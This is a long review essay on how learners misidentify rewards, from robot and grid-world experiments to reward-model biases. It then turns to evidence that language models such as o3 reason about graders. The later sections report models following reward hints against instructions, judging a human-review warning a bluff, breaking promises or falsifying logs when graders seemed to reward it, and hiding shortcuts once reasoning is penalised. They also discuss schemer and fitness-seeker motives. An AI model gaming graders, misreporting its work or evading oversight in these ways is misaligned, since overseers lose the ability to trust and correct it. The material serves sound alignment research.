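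On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learner found the right variables within tens of episodes by acting, while a rival method needed about 1,500 to perform as well. The learner also found them by asking the expert, with far fewer questions than the tens of thousands a standard method needed. On the Atari games, asking the expert didn't help, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score.

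A household robot could use this method to find out whether the kitchen light matters. If it did its chores on an evening when the light stayed on, the trainer would still press the button. That would rule out the light, but the robot could still mistake the button or the trainer's judgment for the goal, because the method finds whatever the score depends on. If the score is the number of presses and the robot can reach the button, the best policy it finds will be to press the button itself. If the robot asks the trainer questions instead, it will learn what the trainer thinks is right, including the trainer's mistakes.

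In these tests the researchers had planted the misleading variable themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common case that arises naturally, in which a network receives observations from several past moments and learns to repeat the previous action. Its remedy needs no experiments only because the designers already know which variable is misleading. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists newer cases, including general-purpose robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

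The fact that some robots ignore instructions suggests that varied chores may not teach a robot to read the note on the fridge. If the table is dirty on exactly the evenings when the note says "table", the robot can tell what to clean by looking at the table, without reading the note.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A reward model has to learn what makes one outcome better than another, rather than copy actions as an imitator does. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated tasks to test whether reward models make the same kind of mistake as imitators: a two-jointed arm touching a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm.

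The researchers produced 324 runs of varying quality for each task and compared every run with every other, which gives 52,326 pairs. They used a formula for the true reward to label the better run in each pair, so at first the labels contained no errors. They then trained a small network to predict which run was better and used its output as the reward for a new policy.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
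|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The arm folded up and spun. The feeding robot pushed the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and the scratching robot turned the end of its arm in circles. These policies scored well on the reward they trained on. In the target task, the learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 points and a competent arm 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6.

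In most of the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the face from the front, so moving it closer to the mouth usually meant moving it further back. The reward model learned that further back was better. On the recorded runs, this rule works almost as well as measuring the distance to the mouth, but a policy that follows it moves the spoon past the mouth. Likewise, a robot that gets very good at producing a bare table will eventually hide objects under the rug.

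Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that made things worse, starting with irrelevant inputs. Performance on the target task depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. Fast arms happened to do slightly better in the data, so the model learned to give a small reward for speed, and the policy got an enormous reward by spinning the arm faster than the recorded arms. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved performance roughly in step with the number removed. This didn't help with the feeding task, where the model had misused a relevant input.

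Imperfect judges also led to worse policies. One simulated judge chose slightly at random, so it mostly erred on pairs close in quality. In one comparison it mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, and the reward model stayed accurate on new pairs, but the policy got much worse. More labels from this judge seemed to make the policy even worse. Random mistakes did little harm in Cotra's example of digit recognition. They are presumably more dangerous here because they can make the reward model overrate some situations, and training pushes a policy toward those situations.

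Another judge never gave a wrong answer but declined to compare runs when both were bad. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on new pairs as one trained on a perfect judge's answers, but the policy trained with it did far worse. A trainer who doesn't press the button on bad evenings is similar to this judge because the robot never learns which failures were worse.

The largest drop in success on the feeding task came when the judge took account of the food but the reward model had no information about where it went. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had that information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view, so the robot could feed someone without seeing the food as long as its reward depended on the food. A household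 reward model with no information about what is under the rug has the same problem, however good the trainer's judgement is.

A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last touch and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the numbers it needed to check this, but performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. By contrast, the reward learned for a simulated running robot, whose true reward is essentially its forward speed, was roughly right once there were enough comparisons. Since networks so readily rely on easy features, a reward model will probably learn the task when one visible quantity expresses it, but no such quantity expresses "the house is in order".

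Two attempted repairs failed. A penalty for behaviour unlike the recorded runs gave the policy something else to exploit. The researchers also updated the reward model over fifty rounds, each time taking ten new runs from the current policy and comparing them with each other and with the old ones, but true performance stayed poor. This is surprising, because the new runs should have included the behaviour the reward model overrated, but the test was only preliminary.

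### Choosing what to compare

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) reports more success from choosing comparisons carefully. "Offline" means the recorded runs are fixed and the learner can only get judgments of which of them are better.

In some small grid worlds, an agent walks to a goal square carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water coincides with success. A reward model can learn to reward calm water, and an agent trained on that reward can get it by stopping anywhere. In other tasks, the misleading cue is the goal's usual position or colour, which correctly identifies the goal in 90% of the training environments.

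The IMPEC method ranks runs in a single list from best to worst. It estimates how uncertain the reward model is, picks the run whose place in the list would reduce that uncertainty most, and asks questions until it finds that place. If the list already has twenty runs, a search that halves the list each time needs at most five questions to rank a new run against all of them.

On a task with a lava-filled barrier, the standard method averaged 8.7 points over five training runs and IMPEC averaged 17.7 with the same number of questions. The standard method's results varied greatly because some of its reward models learned the goal and others learned the cue. The data were consistent with both, so which one a model learned depended on chance differences in training. IMPEC averaged higher than the standard method on all six tasks, but the statistical evidence was weak, and every method did badly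 on a task about finding the right door. Chen and colleagues also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to mistaken answers, which were rare in their experiments.

Careful questions can expose a mistaken rule only if the record includes a run that distinguishes it from the intended goal. If the recorded agents had never stopped anywhere except the goal, no question could have exposed the calm-water rule. The record of the robot's first twenty-one evenings also lacks a run that could distinguish the intended goal from a mistaken one.

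### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when every reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still ran skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

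Running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

A program generated the training levels with different layouts, and the later study used 100,000 of them. The agent learned from this variety to cope with new levels, but it couldn't learn that the coin mattered, because the coin was beside the end wall in every training level. Varying the household chores has the same limitation, because the trainer's approval and the button press still occur together.

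Moving the coin worked much better. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variation, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

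The 2023 study also describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels without any information about reward there. New situations can evidently help even without reward information. The rewards don't favour the coin over the end of the level, so something in the learning method must do so.

CoinRun's agent has a policy that chooses its moves and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different things. The critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its prediction. The policy kept moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot its critic rated highest. So a learner may not have a single reward hypothesis. A household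 robot could similarly predict reward from the button but choose its actions by looking at the table.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This resembles the kitchen robot that kept the oven hot, except that here the reward was correct and only the policy treated a means as the goal.

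These results fit Turner's prediction that a learner will pursue something that has accompanied reward. None of the agents tried to control the reward signal or please anyone. But they were small networks playing games that contained no evaluator, so their behavior is weak evidence about a system that can represent its trainer.

### What the evaluator could see

Sometimes the human judgements already contain the mistake. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. The people judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, which took a person less than an hour.

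OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. It learned instead to put itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

Here the reward model seems to have learned people's judgments correctly, unlike the model that sent the spoon past the mouth, but the judgments were wrong. More clips of the same kind would therefore have reinforced the trick. The white lines changed what people could see, and therefore how they judged the clips.

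The hand is a real experimental example of the rug trick, but it doesn't show that the learner had a theory about its evaluators. The reward model could have learned either "people will think this is a grasp" or "the hand overlaps the object in the picture", and both rules reward the same behaviour. A small network trained from scratch is much more likely to learn the second, which is a task hypothesis in which the task is to make the picture look a certain way.

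### Long, flattering and confident answers

Reward models for chatbots start from networks pretrained on text, but they still rely on superficial cues.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs for each feature. The models' choices differed from the majority view on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of those testing jargon and vagueness. On average, more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with the people's.

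The training data explains part of this. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Jargon barely predicted people's choices, yet the reward models favoured it far more than people did. Such a model has learned something loosely correlated with the evaluators' judgement, rather than the judgement itself, and uses it to favour answers they wouldn't have chosen. The reward models favoured flattery only about as much as people did, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

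In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could compare the models' preferences with the truth instead of with people's opinions. On school mathematics, the oldest model was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the right answer once a language model had padded it from about 170 words to about 480. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, marked down long correct answers. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

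Their test of flattery comes closest to separating the task from the evaluator. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The rate would be 0% for a reward model that tracked only correctness and 100% for one that tracked only the user's opinion.

Some of this deference may be a response to surface wording. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the question among the cues that can influence reward models. A model that gives higher scores to answers repeating the question's words will tend to favour an answer the user has just mentioned. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), adding a stock flattering phrase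 to the start of some answers, both good and bad, reduced a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on familiar kinds of data and 5.8 points on unfamiliar ones.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to each cue and subtracting it. This didn't work for deference, because they couldn't make the models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right or causing some other problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Overall disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models had not overrated flattery.

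Removing one cue can also lead a policy to rely on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward with a penalty for length. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models already score them lower, so the model could increase its reward by cutting them.

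### Which data can separate the hypotheses

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can't tell from a corrected reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another cue or went too far, even if they know the true worth of each answer. The proof constructs cases that differ only in the model that training starts from, and that have identical test results but different outcomes. To tell these cases apart, developers have to train a policy on the corrected reward and measure what it does, including its use of cues they weren't trying to fix. The researchers surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none had reported enough to show that a correction worked.

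Including training data in which the cue and the goal don't coincide can change what a learner learns, but the amount needed varies a lot. In CoinRun, including such data in 2% of levels made a large difference. In some of the grid worlds, standard reward models often learned the goal's usual position even though it was wrong in about 10% of training environments. This may be partly because the CoinRun agent missed a reward whenever it ran past a coin, while the reward models learned from fixed data. But Tien and colleagues kept adding new runs to their reward models' training data, and that didn't help.

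| Explanations to separate | Data that would do it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| The task or a cue that accompanies it | The cue without the goal, scored correctly | Moving the coin worked well, moving the goal in grid worlds less reliably |
| The task or the evaluator's belief | A fooled evaluator, plus an independent record of the truth | Chatbot reward models follow the truth on some questions and the user on others |
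| The evaluator's belief or the button | A press without approval, or approval without a press | None of these experiments included such a case |

The last row is empty because none of these learners could see or reach a reward button. The empty row is therefore no evidence that a robot with a button in the hall would ignore it.

Moving the coin to random places taught the agent to pursue it because the game's code gave points for the coin wherever it was. Adding the missing data for a reward button would not have the same effect. A press by the robot's elbow would instead support the button hypothesis, and as Cohen pointed out, cancelling the reward wouldn't refute it.

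## Whether varied training makes language models reason about reward

The learners in those experiments had no concept of a grader, an automated process that scores a model's output, for example by running tests on its code or applying a reward model to its essay. For a large language model, the reward button is usually a grader. The model learns about graders in pretraining, before its developers train it on many kinds of task.

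Some researchers expect varied tasks to push a model towards working out what the grader rewards and doing that, because this strategy works on all of them. The bit count gave this idea some support, but training doesn't compare finished explanations by length. It strengthens what the model already does, so a strategy the model hardly ever uses may never become common.

### A race between reasoning and habit

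*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turns the idea into a small mathematical model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about how the grader will score it and acts on the conclusion. In any other attempt, it relies on what the post calls local skill, such as habits that work on that task. If *p* is the share of reward-seeking attempts, *r* their average reward and *h* the average reward of the rest, the expected reward on the task is

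*p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *h*

Suppose the household robot thinks about what the trainer will press for on one evening in 100. It gets a press on 80% of those evenings and on 60% of the others, so its expected reward is 0.602 presses an evening. Training can raise this figure by making the first kind of evening more common. The post writes *p* as an S-shaped function of another number, *z*, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. Moving *z* in the direction that raises expected reward gives

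change in *z* ∝ *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *h*)

The last bracket is the skill gap. With the robot's numbers, the right-hand side is about 0.002. If the robot already reasoned about presses on half of all evenings, the right-hand side would be 0.05, or 25 times as large. Reasoning about reward therefore spreads very slowly at first and then speeds up, as Turner argues.

Both skills also improve with practice, and the robot practises its habits on 99 evenings out of 100. If the habits start earning presses 80% of the time before the reasoning has become common, the gap closes and the reasoning stops spreading. On a single task, then, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage that habits are slow to remove, or by improving so quickly that it overtakes them despite little practice.

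### How many tasks it takes

Training on several tasks affects whether a model learns to reason about reward, because some of what it learns on one task carries over to others. A robot that thinks about the trainer's verdict while clearing the table might become more likely to think about it while sorting the post, whereas getting better at stacking plates doesn't help it care for the ferns.

In the simplest version, all *N* tasks are alike, and a fraction *c* of each task's update carries over to every other task. The tendency to reason about reward then grows 1 + *c*(*N* − 1) times as fast as it would on one task. If habits don't transfer at all, they improve no faster than they would on one task, so with enough tasks, reasoning about reward overtakes them. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of tasks the critical diversity. In its calculations, the critical diversity rises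 as the starting value of *p* falls, and plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line.

A rough calculation shows where such a line could come from. The head start is the skill gap times the learning rate, added up over the time before the habits catch up. While *p* is small, reasoning becomes common only if the head start is about 1/*p*. If each chore provides a head start of 10 and the reasoning transfers perfectly, a robot that begins by reasoning about presses on one evening in 1,000 needs about 100 chores. A robot that begins at one evening in 10,000 needs about 1,000. If only a tenth of each update carries over, the first robot also needs about 1,000 chores.

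This depends heavily on habits staying specific to the chore where they were learned. If everything transferred equally well, all the learning rates in this version would rise by the same factor, so training would go faster but end in the same place, however many chores there were. *Physics of RL* also simulates tasks that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. More variety still led to more reward-seeking in that simulation, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills did.

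When the robot that reads a note every evening does what the note asks, it isn't reasoning about reward. The equations therefore count this as local skill, even though it transfers to every chore. A reader of the post raised a similar problem with arithmetic, which generalises widely without being reward-seeking. Varied chores favour thinking about presses over reading the note only if thinking about presses earns more of them. It might if the notes are vague or, as in Cotra's prediction, if the trainer makes mistakes that the robot can foresee. If the notes are clear and the trainer looks under the rug, there is hardly any skill gap for variety to amplify.

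### Testing the equations

*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. It treats the tendency to seek reward as a single number and adds up the transfer between tasks as if the effects never interfered. It also assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward, although a robot that has worked out what the trainer wants still needs the skill to carry the plates. The post notes that dropping this last assumption would make reward-seeking win more easily. A reader suggested the opposite, that if reward-seeking mostly relies on skill at the particular task, it may not be worth learning, because the same effort could go into improving that skill.

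The post proposes testing the theory on small language models, where researchers can control the important quantities. They would choose tasks where reasoning about the grader helps, train a model to do some of this reasoning, and then apply reinforcement learning on one task or many. If the theory is right, a model that trains on more tasks should need less of the initial training. No such experiment has yet tested this prediction.

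Similar equations have had some success with other behaviours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours will change during reinforcement learning from how common each one is beforehand and how much extra reward it earns. Its formula also contains the product *p*(1 − *p*) and the gap in reward. The developers fitted one constant to a single training run and compared predictions with results across 318 runs. They found that using both quantities gave more accurate predictions than using the starting frequency alone. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives related equations for training on automatically checked answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published by researchers from several AI organisations, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that it worked across different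 training set-ups.

One strategy need not take over everywhere. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from pretraining on different problems. A household robot might likewise water the ferns out of habit and think about the trainer only when sorting ambiguous letters. Chance could matter too. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first.

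### Several motives that earn the same reward

A model could also learn one general strategy without wanting reward for its own sake. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask how strongly each possible motive would cause training to preserve it. In their causal diagram for a coding model, the model's actions affect whether tests pass and what score a reward model gives. These determine the reward, the reward determines which patterns of thought survive training, and the surviving patterns influence what the model does once people are using it.

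Three families of motive do equally well in the basic diagram. Fitness-seekers want to survive training or want something that leads almost directly to survival, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes later, such as long-term power, and earn reward so that they survive training and can pursue it. The third family is a combination of narrower motives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

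Suppose the household robot's maker will keep using it only if it earns enough presses. Four robots with different motivations could then earn exactly the same presses. The first wants presses, and the second wants to stay in use. The third wants to cover the country in ferns and knows that it must first stay in use. The fourth likes bare tables, sorted letters and agreeing with the trainer. A robot that wants what the trainer really wants would earn fewer presses if the trainer sometimes rewarded the rug trick.

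Varied training should make the patchwork less likely. When the robot has no habit for a chore but can guess what will earn a press, training strengthens the broader motive that led to the guess. Mallen and Shlegeris think a patchwork could survive anyway, because a developer may use thousands of tasks but only a handful of ways to score them. A separate motive for each scoring method would then be enough. For example, if the trainer judges all forty chores by glancing in from the hall, they provide only one kind of incentive.

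When several motives fit training equally well, something else has to decide between them. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other influences implicit priors, and they point in different directions:

- A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer of the network's parameters than a patchwork, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
- Habits are quick, so pressure to save computation favours the patchwork. It also favours fitness-seekers over schemers, who have to reason about why reward serves their long-term aims.
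- There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting to survive training, so a simple count favours schemers.
- Text from pretraining and developers' own descriptions of good behaviour may make the intended motive easy to learn.

Nobody has put reliable weights on these. Training also ends well before behaviour is perfect. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many models probably finish training without trying some cheats that would have earned more reward, so a motive that earns slightly less reward can survive.

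Mallen divides the first family further in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026. A model might want reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. It might care only about the return on its present action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less:

*G<sub>t</sub>* = *r<sub>t</sub>* + γ*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

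Here γ is the discount on later rewards. Developers often give a language model one reward at the end of a task, in which case both motives lead to the same behaviour. A third motive is to be the model used after training, and a model with this motive will give up reward if that helps.

Mallen describes an "honest test" that could separate this third kind from a model that wants reward. The developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in a sealed environment, where it can set its reward to the maximum. The model can foresee that accepting may stop them from releasing it. A model that cares only about present reward should accept, while one that wants to stay in use should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer. Training models until they stop accepting may produce models that no longer trust such offers, or that have a motive the test can't detect.

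### What o3 wrote about its graders

Real examples of reward-seeking partly prompted *Physics of RL*. The paper cites transcripts in the appendix of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The transcripts are from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a chain of thought, or working notes, before it answers.

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced this reasoning back through o3's training by comparing versions saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Metagaming is their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's fictional scenario. In one test, the model fills in a survey privately and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which may refuse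 it upgrades if its answers look power-seeking. While deciding what to tell the board, o3 wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

On alignment tests, o3 went from remarking that it might be facing such a test in 2% of attempts to doing so in 20.6%. On ability tests it never did so, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In a task where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying a log, metagaming became steadily more common while reasoning length hardly changed. Later versions also searched more often for a program that might be grading them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw metagaming increase in more recent training runs too.

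The reasoning often had no clear effect on what the model did. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started, and successful cheating stayed very rare across the training tasks. The sceptical essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* re-examines the published transcripts and questions OpenAI's interpretation of them.

Safety training had mixed effects. In the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large drop in the log task is hard to interpret, because the model might have stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing about them.

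### When the hint contradicts the instruction

A model that metagames may still do what the user asks, so researchers also need tasks in which pursuing reward conflicts with following the instruction. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very simple one. The instruction asks for a number but doesn't call for an odd one, while a hint beside it indicates that an odd number gets the reward. The researchers measured how often o3 followed the hint.

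Versions of the model from late in its ability training followed the hint more often than early versions or the released model did. They also did so when the label was "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so they weren't just copying any number they saw. The researchers also wrote the hint in brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. By the end of the training, the model decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

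The model still sometimes followed the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to. It also sometimes followed the hint after being warned that a person would review its reasoning. Some transcripts included reasoning that the warning was a bluff because nobody would have time to check so much data.

One commenter argued that only a model that cares about reward on the present task would do this, since a schemer would avoid anything so obvious. The researcher replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint. A schemer might also judge, correctly, that a lapse in a toy task wouldn't lead to expensive retraining. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is", meaning that we can't tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or for some further purpose.

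A household robot could behave the same way if it saw "reward for odd numbers" written on a card by the button, because it might think the card was part of the trainer's instructions. An ideal test would change what a model believes about its grader without mentioning the grader in the task.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of made-up documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward one harmless code style, such as single quotation marks, and users prefer another, such as double quotation marks. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks whose instructions didn't favour either style.

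The documents had to describe the grader and the user as having opposite preferences. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that others shared it. A model that switched to double quotation marks after reading that the grader liked them might have been trying to please the user. If the model has also read that users dislike them, trying to please the user no longer explains the switch.

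The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies. If the first copy uses the style in a fraction *R*<sub>1</sub> of its answers and the second in a fraction *R*<sub>2</sub>, it is

ln(*R*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *R*<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(*R*<sub>2</sub>/(1 − *R*<sub>2</sub>))

A positive number means the model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference more than the user's. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the user-trained model slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

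They then applied the test to four versions of o3 from different points in its ability training, using 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a set of fictional European laws. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so the later versions were probably not just better at learning from the documents.

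The largest effect involved honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. The documents said either that graders reward finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
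|---|---|---|
| Early in ability training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in ability training | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it thought honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary test could easily have made it look better behaved.

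The shift towards the grader's preference was also larger in models that had been trained to cheat. Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding tasks in which they could score well by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift on one measure of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the models had also learned something more general about satisfying graders.

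Some evidence suggests that reasoning about graders earns reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, as one would expect if there were a skill gap of the kind *Physics of RL* describes. They also cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

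The o3 results come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) attempted an independent replication by applying the method to Olmo 3, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs strongly enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to make the method work on theirs.

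Even the positive results don't show that varied training was responsible. The later versions of o3 had more training than the earlier ones, and the experiment didn't control for how varied that training was. *Physics of RL* predicts that two models with equal amounts of training will differ if one of them sees more kinds of task. Comparing two such models would be a much better test.

### Why cheating doesn't reveal the motive

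A model's cheating is easier to measure than its motives. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report claiming that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The article also quotes a warning that cheating when little is at stake is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings.

Whether varied training makes a model reason about reward depends on why the model cheats. A model that learned one trick for passing software tests may never do anything similar elsewhere, whereas a model that looks for whatever the grader will accept could find a new trick for each task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes present misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of the second model. It adds that such a model would adapt quickly to a new grader, since it would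 mostly need to update its beliefs about what earns reward.

A low rate of cheating is just as ambiguous. The late version of o3 rarely broke its promise when it believed that graders rewarded honesty. Similarly, a robot that never sweeps anything under the rug may care about the house, or it may have noticed that the trainer now checks under the rug.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the model writes its reasons down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against the written reasoning may only make a model better at avoiding detection. For example, if developers penalised every mention of a shortcut, the model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Someone who only counted the mentions would then think the model had become much more honest.

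The motives do lead to different behaviour in other tests, at least in their pure forms:

| What the model pursues | Takes a shortcut that the grader would miss | Changes course when its beliefs about the grader change | Accepts maximum reward at the cost of its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | No | No | No |
| A patchwork of habits | If training rewarded that shortcut | Rarely | Depends on the habits |
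| Reward on the present task | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it believes the offer |
| Staying in use | If it expects nobody to find out | Yes, while the grader affects its future | No |

The third column comes closest to separating the task from the evaluator. If a model changes its behaviour when the grader's supposed preference changes, even against the user's wishes, it isn't acting only on what the user wants. But this test can't distinguish a model that wants the evaluator's approval from one that wants the reward signal. Both would have made the same choices, because the grader always rewarded what it preferred in the documents that Højmark and colleagues wrote.

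Their method could also be adapted to test whether a model pursues the grader's approval or the reward signal. One set of documents might say that the grader approves of single quotation marks, but that a software fault gives the reward to answers with double ones. A second set would reverse the two styles. A model that pursues approval would use whichever style the grader liked, while one that pursues the signal would use whichever style the fault rewarded. This would be the equivalent of the elbow press for a language model, and it wouldn't require giving the model access to a real button.
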